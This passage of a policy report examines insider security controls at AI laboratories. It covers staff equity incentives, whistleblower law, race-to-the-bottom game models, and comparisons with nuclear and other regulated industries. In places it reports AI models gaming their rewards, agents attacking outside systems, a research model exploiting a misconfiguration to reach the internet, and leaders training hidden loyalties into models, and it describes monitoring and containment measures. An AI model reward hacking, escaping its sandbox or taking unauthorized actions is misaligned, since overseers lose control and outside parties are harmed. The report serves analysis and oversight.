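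During those weeks, the old text would still state that nobody accesses the weights alone. A prosecutor could call that a misleading statement about compliance. The company would reply that the law gives it 30 days to publish the new text, and a judge might well agree.

Anthropic would normally disclose a noteworthy departure in its next Risk Report, but leadership would decide whether this one was noteworthy. The report could come as late as February 2027, and by then the training run would probably be over and the second approver might be back.

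Outsiders would have even less basis for objecting at OpenAI. Its framework lists approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, but copying model weights doesn't change the infrastructure, so leadership could stop requiring a second approval for access to the weights without contradicting that text. The Safety and Security Committee could order the requirement restored the same day if someone told it about the change.

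A laboratory that wanted to bind itself more tightly could add two sentences to the document that SB 53 enforces. The first would require a second person's approval for any access to model weights. Anthropic has already published the substance of this rule, so including it would tell a thief nothing new. The second would promise 30 days' public notice before the company loosens any listed control or changes the notice rule itself. Leaders could still break the promise, but they would have to do so openly or lie about it.

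Without those sentences, only the staff who work with the weights, including the engineers whose approval nobody asks for any more, would be certain to know by Friday evening.

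## Staff whose pay is tied to the firm

An engineer who wants to tell outsiders that leadership has dropped a security rule probably holds much of her wealth in the company she would be speaking against.

### How stock pay works

Laboratories usually pay engineers a salary plus stock options or restricted stock units. An option lets the employee buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant. A unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions, chiefly staying in the job. Most of Anthropic's units require four years' service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. They also depended on the company's stock-market listing, so until November 2026 even staff who had completed the required service did not have the shares. At many start-ups, employees who leave before a one-year "cliff" get no stock.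 OpenAI removed its cliff in December 2025 to compete for engineers, as Walker (2025) explained in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*.

While a company is private, its staff cannot sell vested shares on an exchange, and they generally need its consent to sell to anyone else. They wait for a tender offer, in which the company or investors it approves buy staff shares at a set price. Leadership decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. When SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock in late 2024, only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could sell, Fortune (2024) reported. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, an average of roughly $11 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). About 75 of them reached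 the $30 million limit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in August 2026.

Anthropic's staff can now sell shares on the Nasdaq, but the company still controls the timing. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must commit in writing to the number, price and date of each sale, and many must then wait 60 days. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior executives. The rule reduces insider trading and lets executives speak more openly to staff. But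 it also leaves an engineer who knows of a hidden security lapse exposed to the share price for months, which gives her a reason to hope the lapse stays hidden.

### How much is at stake

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Fore (2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, citing the Wall Street Journal). That is about six times what Google paid around the time of its listing, after adjusting for inflation. Altman owned no OpenAI stock at the time, so his engineers had a larger direct stake in the share price than he did.

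Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting the exercise price, and about $48.1 billion of that had not vested, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Divided equally among the 5,300 people the company employed in September, the unvested part would come to about $9 million per person. The real distribution is probably very uneven, because Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and early joiners got their options at much lower prices.

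Many staff also choose to keep their shares. Fewer employees sold in Anthropic's tender offer last spring than investors had hoped, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026). The offer paid $25.91 a share, and the price at the November listing was $83.

### What one engineer would lose

Suppose Anthropic hired an engineer in January 2025 and granted her 72,000 units, which vest in equal monthly instalments over four years. At $83 a share, the grant is worth about $1.5 million a year, close to OpenAI's average. By the end of December 2026, half have vested and she has sold none. She then discovers that the company has stopped requiring a second person to approve access to model weights.

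| What she does | Her unvested shares, worth $3.0 million | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and says nothing | She continues to earn about $125,000 of them a month | None |
| Resigns and joins a rival | She forfeits them | The rival may offer a new grant that replaces them |
| Resigns and criticises the company in public | She forfeits them | Rivals may hesitate to hire her; if the share price falls by 5 per cent, her vested shares lose $150,000 |
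| Reports the change and is dismissed | She forfeits them unless she can prove unlawful retaliation | A lawsuit that may take years |

Competition for staff makes it easy for employees to leave a laboratory but hard for them to speak out. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. His case was unusual because he was a prominent researcher and his new employer shared many of his concerns.

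Selling their stock can also make staff more independent. An engineer with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose her job, which few civil servants can.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI is the clearest example of how staff with shares can affect a struggle over control. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of its parent charity dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders who held no OpenAI stock, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned. The board gave staff almost no further explanation.

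Over the weekend investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and said it would match their pay.

On Monday staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. About 500 people signed the first version, and the total soon passed 700 of roughly 770 employees. The signatories included Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

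OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at risk. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. If Altman and most of his colleagues had left, the sale would probably have collapsed and the shares might have become nearly worthless. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

But money can't explain every signature. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff during 2023, so about half of the signatories had been there less than a year and had few or no vested shares to sell, although they stood to lose their unvested ones. Many liked Altman or feared for their work. Some later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign. The threat also carried little risk, given Microsoft's promise. The board's silence may have mattered most, because staff had to choose between a leader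 they knew and an accusation that nobody would explain.

No published data separate self-interest from loyalty to colleagues as motives for signing. Comparing signatories who could sell shares in the tender offer with those who could not would help, but it might show little because so few people declined to sign. Both motives led staff to the same decision, and although the charity had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, the dismissal lasted only five days against staff opposition.

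A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or security, had caused the dismissal. The crisis is therefore not evidence that staff would defend a leader they knew was misusing a model. Directors who remove a chief executive still need to persuade the workforce quickly, as the crisis showed, and secrecy about security would make that harder.

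### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares or being excluded from future tender offers, which would have left them unable to sell their shares.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign. His stock was worth about $1.7 million, according to Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has written about the case.

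Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents containing it, with his signature. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested stock, told former employees that it never would, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. It later said that current and former staff could take part in tender offers on equal terms. Kokotajlo, who had been willing to lose his shares, therefore kept them. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them.

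Lawyers for several OpenAI employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The commission does not appear to have taken any public action. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that OpenAI changed its contracts, but the law that had allowed the old ones stayed mostly the same. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but few people would risk their savings on a court doing so.

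### What officials stand to lose

A civil servant's salary does not rise if her agency cuts corners, and for most it cannot exceed about $200,000. If she leaves, she keeps the pension she has earned unless she commits one of a few crimes such as espionage.

Federal law also makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take a substantial part in an official matter that affects her own finances, with exceptions for small holdings and some other cases (18 U.S.C. 208). The statute exempts the President and Vice President. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison. An official with $3 million in unvested shares in an AI company could not lawfully help decide whether that company's model was safe to release. At a laboratory, nearly everyone who makes that decision has a similar financial stake.

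Officials swear to support and defend the Constitution, not the President or their agency. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and following an order is no defence if an ordinary person would have known it was unlawful. Courts presume an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks being wrong. A separate statute protects civil servants who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation.

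Inspectors general work inside the major agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency head, and can demand the agency's records. The Whistleblower Protection Act lets most civil servants report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Intelligence agency staff have separate, weaker protections and may disclose classified information only to approved recipients.

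These protections often fail in practice. Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency, complained to congressional staff and the Pentagon's inspector general about a costly surveillance programme. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act over documents he had kept. They dropped all ten felony counts the next year in return for a guilty plea to a minor offence, but by then he had lost his career. The board that hears whistleblowers' appeals had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

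The state's advantage therefore comes more from how little most of its staff gain by staying quiet than from how it protects those who speak. An official who keeps a secret for her boss may earn a promotion, while an engineer at a private lab who does the same may earn several million dollars.

### Whistleblower law for laboratory staff

California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a manager who can act on it, and employees who refuse to take part in a violation. If the company punishes an employee within 90 days of such a report, the law presumes retaliation until the company offers another reason. The weakness, as LawAI notes, is that the employee must reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation, so the section does not protect her if she reports only that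 something is dangerous.

SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law uses that term for the risk that a model could contribute, in one of a few listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Companies may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors on the reports every quarter, excluding any director a report accuses.

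The law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Gantt notes that nobody is sure whom this covers, though it clearly leaves out contractors. An engineer who maintains the servers that hold the weights might not qualify. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, adds that the law does not expressly let people recover lost earnings. Recovering lost earnings would be the most important remedy for someone who has forfeited $3 million in shares.

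| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover dangers that break no law? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | No | Reinstatement and damages |
| SB 53 | Certain safety staff at developers of the most powerful models | Only catastrophic risks | Court orders and legal fees |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | No, mainly securities violations and fraud | Reinstatement and back pay |
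| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former staff, and contractors | Rarely; it mainly covers breaches of EU law | Varies by country |
| British Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many contractors | Yes, if health or safety is in danger | Compensation without a cap |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former staff, and contractors | Yes | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

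The EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up a reporting channel, and an employer that punishes someone who reported must prove it had another reason. In some circumstances the directive also protects people who go to the press, which the Californian laws do not. An engineer in Munich who finds that her laboratory has ignored its duties to the AI Office therefore has more protected ways to report it than a colleague in San Francisco.

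Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OpenAI is still private and is now expected to list in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*). The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants at both private and listed companies 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Reporting a false statement to investors about access to weights could qualify for an award, which makes this one of the few laws that could compensate someone for lost shares.

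Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, a standard close to the one for civil servants. It would also override confidentiality and arbitration agreements. The bill had not passed by January 2026 and does not appear to have passed since.

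Suppose leadership told an engineer in San Francisco to train a hidden loyalty into a model. If she refused, section 1102.5 might not protect her, because no federal statute specifically forbids this. If she counted as safety staff under SB 53, she could argue that the model would evade its developer's control, which is one of the listed risks, but the company would reply that the model was doing what its developer wanted. She would have a stronger case if the laboratory's SB 53 framework ruled out hidden loyalties, because breaking the framework breaks the law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that. Specific written rules therefore protect staff as well as binding leaders. Soldiers and civil servants who refuse an order similarly need a law that the order would break.

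If she reported it to the government, the Defend Trade Secrets Act would protect her from liability for disclosing trade secrets only if she told an official or a lawyer in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of law.

### Those who spoke anyway

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI laboratories, eleven of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to stop using vested stock to punish it, to create anonymous channels to directors and regulators, and to protect people who go public after other channels have failed. SB 53 later required an anonymous channel, but only within the company.

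All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Five of the seven who had left gave their names, including Kokotajlo. He joined in 2022, so on a four-year vesting schedule he also gave up about half of his original grant by resigning. Other staff resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over safety and must have forfeited unvested shares too, though few have said how much.

A second staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. It is hard to tell how much its signatories risked, since Dario Amodei published his own essay within two months and Altman agreed with it.

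Some staff clearly speak out despite the money, but nobody can count those who stayed silent because of it. The 2024 letter suggests that stock pay may delay criticism more than it prevents it, because the staff most willing to sign a warning had already left. They could no longer see whether internal rules had changed.

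## Competition and the cost of slow controls

A rule that requires a colleague's approval delays every honest engineer as well as a thief. If a cluster of chips costs $2 million a day and sits idle for three hours until an approver wakes up, the wait costs $250,000. A late release costs much more. Anthropic took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, each week of delay would cost the company $126 million in revenue, and some customers might move to a rival for good.

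Closed projects slow work less visibly, by limiting how many people can spot a mistake or suggest a better method. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Strict vetting also slows hiring. In 2024, the fastest 90% of the US government's Top Secret clearances took roughly eight months on average. A laboratory that took that long would lose many of its candidates to competitors.

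No laboratory appears to have published how long its staff wait for approvals or how much a closed project slows its members. The available figures are for checks on AI agents. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, needs roughly 20 per cent extra computing. When that system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

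Anthropic was short of human reviewers. By spring 2026 it was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them, and a person had to review each one that its software flagged. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. A second approver for model weights could make the same mistake. Someone who gets forty requests a day will probably stop reading them closely, which weakens the control even if the rule stays the same.

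### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of how competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

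A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between its own success and a rival's.
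- It would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, where *n* is the number of teams. In those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting precautions when a further cut would lose them as much as it gains. This happens at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two bitter rivals and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. At that value of μ, a team with the lowest capability and no precautions ties with a fully careful team with the highest capability.

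Armstrong and colleagues also solved two versions in which teams know more. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk in every version of the model. Adding teams usually raises it too, as does giving teams more knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity, so it must take more risk when the second team is close behind. Anthropic's framework follows similar logic, since the company promises to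 delay on its own only while it has a significant lead.

The result on knowledge implies an unexpected benefit of secrecy, since teams that cannot gauge one another's capabilities have less reason to cut corners. But the paper also notes that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build trust and reach agreements.

The paper contains no data, so its percentages illustrate incentives rather than estimate real risk. It also treats safety as a single quantity and assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Insider theft doesn't fit that assumption well, because a thief can take dangerous weights from a company that is losing the race.

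### Two firms and one control

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Either can adopt a control that cuts its chance of an insider disaster from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. If only one firm adopts the control, it works more slowly and its chance of winning falls to 30 per cent. If both adopt it, each again has a 50 per cent chance.

Let *D* be what a firm loses if a disaster happens there. If a firm is the only one to adopt controls, it can expect 30 − 0.01*D*. If it doesn't adopt them, it can expect 50 − 0.04*D*. Adopting is better for the firm only if 0.03*D* is more than 20, so *D* must exceed about 667.

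The next table shows what a firm can expect if a disaster would cost it 100, as much as the prize is worth.

| | Rival adopts the control | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | 49 | 29 |
| Firm does not | 66 | 46 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 17 more without the control. Both firms therefore refuse it and earn 46 each, although each would earn 49 if both adopted it. An agreement to adopt it would need enforcement, because each firm could raise its expected earnings from 49 to 66 by secretly dropping the control.

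Society may lose far more from a disaster than the firm does. If one did 10,000 of damage to everyone else, one firm's control would prevent an expected loss of 300. The 20 that the careful firm gives up would go to its rival, so society as a whole would not lose it.

A company can't lose more than it owns. If the prize were $1 trillion, the threshold would be about $6.7 trillion, more than three times what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. A firm with other large businesses, such as Google, has more to lose from a disaster and could have somewhat more reason to be careful. The $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 would not change the calculation. Leaders might still adopt the control because they care about the victims, but the example shows how much they would have to care.

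The threshold depends on the size of the prize, the ground the control costs and the risk it removes.

| Assumption changed | Disaster must cost the firm more than |
|---|---|
| None | 667 |
| The control removes the risk completely | 500 |
| A disaster also forfeits the prize | 610, on top of the prize |
| The risk is 20% without the control and 5% with it | 133 |
| The control costs 2 points of the chance of winning, not 20 | 67 |
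| The prize is worth 1,000 | 6,667 |

Making the control faster helps much more than making it perfect. A laboratory that answered access requests in five minutes instead of five hours might remove most of the cost of going first, without any law or agreement. A higher risk also makes the control more attractive, but a firm that has never suffered a disaster may underestimate that risk. The last row is the most worrying because the temptation to skip controls grows with the value of the technology.

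The example assumes that the firms choose once. Real firms compete for years and could match each other's precautions, but only if they could see them. Laboratories keep much of their insider security secret. Mitch and colleagues argue that a laboratory may have less reason to invest in security if it believes its peers are not. An enforceable joint standard would remove the disadvantage of adopting controls first.

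### Controls that protect a lead

Some controls raise a firm's chance of winning the race even though they slow it down. Suppose leaks to a rival would lower that chance by 8 percentage points, and a control that stops them would lower it by 5 points through delay. The firm gains 3 points overall, so it would adopt the control even if a disaster would do it no harm. Limits on copying weights, closed projects and restricted code repositories can all have this effect.

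A company gains little competitive advantage from preventing misuse by its own leaders. If a chief executive had a hidden loyalty trained into a model, the company would not lose ground to its competitors. An independent reviewer who could stop him would slow the company down, as would logs that executives can't delete or a rule that a second person must approve their use of an unreleased model. Unless customers, governments or staff demand such checks, a company under race pressure has only its conscience as a reason to accept the delay.

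This asymmetry would explain much of what laboratories have published. All ten controls on Anthropic's ASL-3 list restrict access to model weights or guard against their removal, and none is aimed at a leader who misuses a model he is allowed to use. Only Anthropic's goal of logging all critical AI development would go further.

Some controls, such as requiring a second approver, hinder both an engineer who wants to sell the weights and one whose boss has told her to copy them. A second approver is less useful against the boss's order, since the approver may report to the same boss.

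Commercial interest doesn't guarantee good protection of secrets. A theft by a foreign government may do a laboratory little harm in its main markets, where its competitors are other American companies, and may never happen at all. Controls that slow a release are certain to delay it, and the laboratory loses customers at once.

### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

The most direct evidence of race pressure comes from emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The employees worried that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released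 on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures in response.

Other staff had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They told the newspaper that management brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly. Outside researchers said they were treated similarly. When Hacktron AI showed that it could break into the company's systems, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group got $500 for a flaw that exposed users' private chats. Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, reported in November that OpenAI was raising its rewards.

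OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company took all such concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and had acted immediately on the flaws researchers reported. He conceded "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development.

In November, Reuters reported that the warnings had begun before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people said staff had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some directors after an outside hacker had taken details of the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means any employee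 could have read those details.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". NDTV reported that OpenAI's spokeswoman told Reuters the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

Most of these accounts come from anonymous or former staff, who may be more critical than those who stayed silent. Poor security can also have causes other than competition. Joshua Saxe, who runs technology at a security firm, blamed OpenAI's very fast growth as well as its focus on beating competitors. Many of the complaints concern hackers and AI agents, so they are only indirect evidence of how the company treats controls on its own people. But the executives reportedly cited the release schedule to the two employees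 as the reason for not waiting. That is the kind of race pressure in the two-firm example, unless the schedule had more to do with investors or customers than with rivals.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also accepted delays in 2026 that would be unexpected in a simple race. Anthropic's began before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

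Anthropic reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, which is an insider control in the strict sense. It also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, which makes theft harder for both employees and hackers. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

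OpenAI stopped more work, though later in the year. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. This was in addition to the two-week training pause and the delay to its largest run. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also declared an internal "code red" that mobilised more than 250 people, according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*.

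In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after barring internet access and setting teams of AI agents to try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026). Frenkel and colleagues reported that the company also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. Months earlier, executives had reportedly overridden similar concerns to meet a release date.

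The companies lost time and money through these decisions, so firms do sometimes slow down despite race pressure. But the decisions differ from the unilateral adoption in the two-firm example. Both companies restricted training in the same summer, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked other organisations and drawn the attention of the White House. Within weeks both companies had resumed most of the work they had paused. Most of the new measures contain AI models or keep out hackers, and none that the companies have described stops a chief executive from misusing a model.

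Competition can also encourage caution, because a reputation for carelessness slows a company down when talent is scarce. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior safety staff had already left. Freedman still expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts would last.

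A laboratory that slows down without telling anyone gives its rivals no reason to slow down too. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some training itself (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

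### Races between states

Governments have loosened insider controls under pressure as well. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. The project's head, General Leslie Groves, divided the work into compartments and restricted discussion between them. But Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, persuaded him to let scientists there discuss the whole problem at regular meetings. Army security officers distrusted Oppenheimer because of his communist friends and relatives. In July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

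Groves also accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the scientists it sent. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

Groves's compartmentalization of information could itself be dangerous. Workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than they assumed. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw how much they were storing together, and Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to explain the risk.

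The armed forces resisted some controls after the war too. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, some of them guarded by a single American sentry. Members of Congress who toured the bases came home alarmed. The weapons laboratories developed an electronic lock, the permissive action link, that keeps a weapon from working without a code. Many officers objected that a lock might fail or that the code might not arrive in time, but in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons assigned to NATO.

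The dispute continued over other weapons. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. The Navy had no comparable locks on its submarine missiles until the 1990s.

An officer who fears that a lock will delay a launch has much the same complaint as an engineer whose training run is waiting for an approver. But the officer's service loses no income from the delay, because Congress pays for the weapons, and it has no domestic rival that can take its place by being less careful. When the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos, it owned both and could set the same rules for both. In the two-firm example,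 a single owner would adopt the control in both firms because it would not care which one won.

A government competing with a foreign rival is in the same position as one of the two firms. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security requirements could slow American laboratories and help competitors in China that do not face similar rules. But a government has more reason than a firm to accept some delay, because a disaster would harm its own citizens and it can't declare bankruptcy and leave them with the damage.

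The stage of the work also matters. Kennedy's locks went onto finished weapons and did not slow the scientists designing the next ones, but a laboratory's controls on model weights apply to files its engineers work on every day. Los Alamos in 1943 is a closer comparison. The government was still inventing the weapon it had to guard, and Groves overruled his own security officers to keep the work moving.

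## Private companies that guard dangerous things under state law

A private contractor employs the technicians who assemble America's nuclear warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas. The government owns the plant, decides who gets a clearance and can prosecute anyone who gives away its secrets. An AI laboratory differs from a weapons site in having private owners and little legal authority behind its insider controls. Four American industries help separate the effects of these two differences, because in each, private companies hold dangerous things or secrets under laws that govern, or until recently governed, who may have access to them.

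| | Who vets staff | Who can loosen the rules | Who punishes a breach of the rules | Do competitors bear the same cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | The operator, using an FBI record check | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission and the courts | Other reactors do, gas plants do not |
| Defence contractors with clearances | The government | The Defense Department, with other agencies | The government, mainly by ending classified work | Yes, all bidders for classified work |
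| Pathogen laboratories | The FBI, plus the laboratory for the worst agents | Health and agriculture departments | Those departments and the courts | Yes, within the United States |
| High-risk chemical plants to July 2023 | The operator, plus a federal watchlist check | Department of Homeland Security | The same department | Yes, if also rated high-risk |
| The same plants since | The operator | The operator | Usually only the operator | Each chooses its own |
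| AI laboratories | The company | Leadership | Mainly the company | Each chooses its own |

### Nuclear power plants

Companies own most of the roughly 95 working reactors in the United States. Each operator decides who may enter the sensitive parts of its plant without an escort, following a process set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator verifies the applicant's identity, checks their recent jobs, credit and reputation, and has a psychologist or psychiatrist assess them. It also takes their fingerprints, which the NRC passes to the FBI for a criminal records search. A company official then weighs the results. Rejected applicants can see the reasons and ask for an independent review.

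The operator could do most of this without the state, but not the FBI search, which Congress authorised in 1986. An AI laboratory can pay a firm to search court records but has no similar way to get the FBI's files searched.

Applicants must consent to the investigation. They can withdraw their consent, but under federal regulations (eCFR), withdrawal is sufficient cause to refuse or end access. Every other American reactor operator must ask for the same consent, so a worker who objects can't avoid it by moving to another American plant.

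Staff must report colleagues whose behaviour worries them. Each year operators carry out enough random drug and alcohol tests to cover at least half the workforce. A worker who fails a test loses access for at least 14 days the first time and for five years the second, and anyone who cheats on a test loses access permanently. A Californian AI laboratory that tested its engineers at random would probably lose a privacy lawsuit.

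An operator writes its own security plan, which the NRC must approve. It can later change the plan without permission only if the change doesn't make the plan less effective. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could have tightened its security framework without permission, but would have needed a regulator's consent to exclude more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

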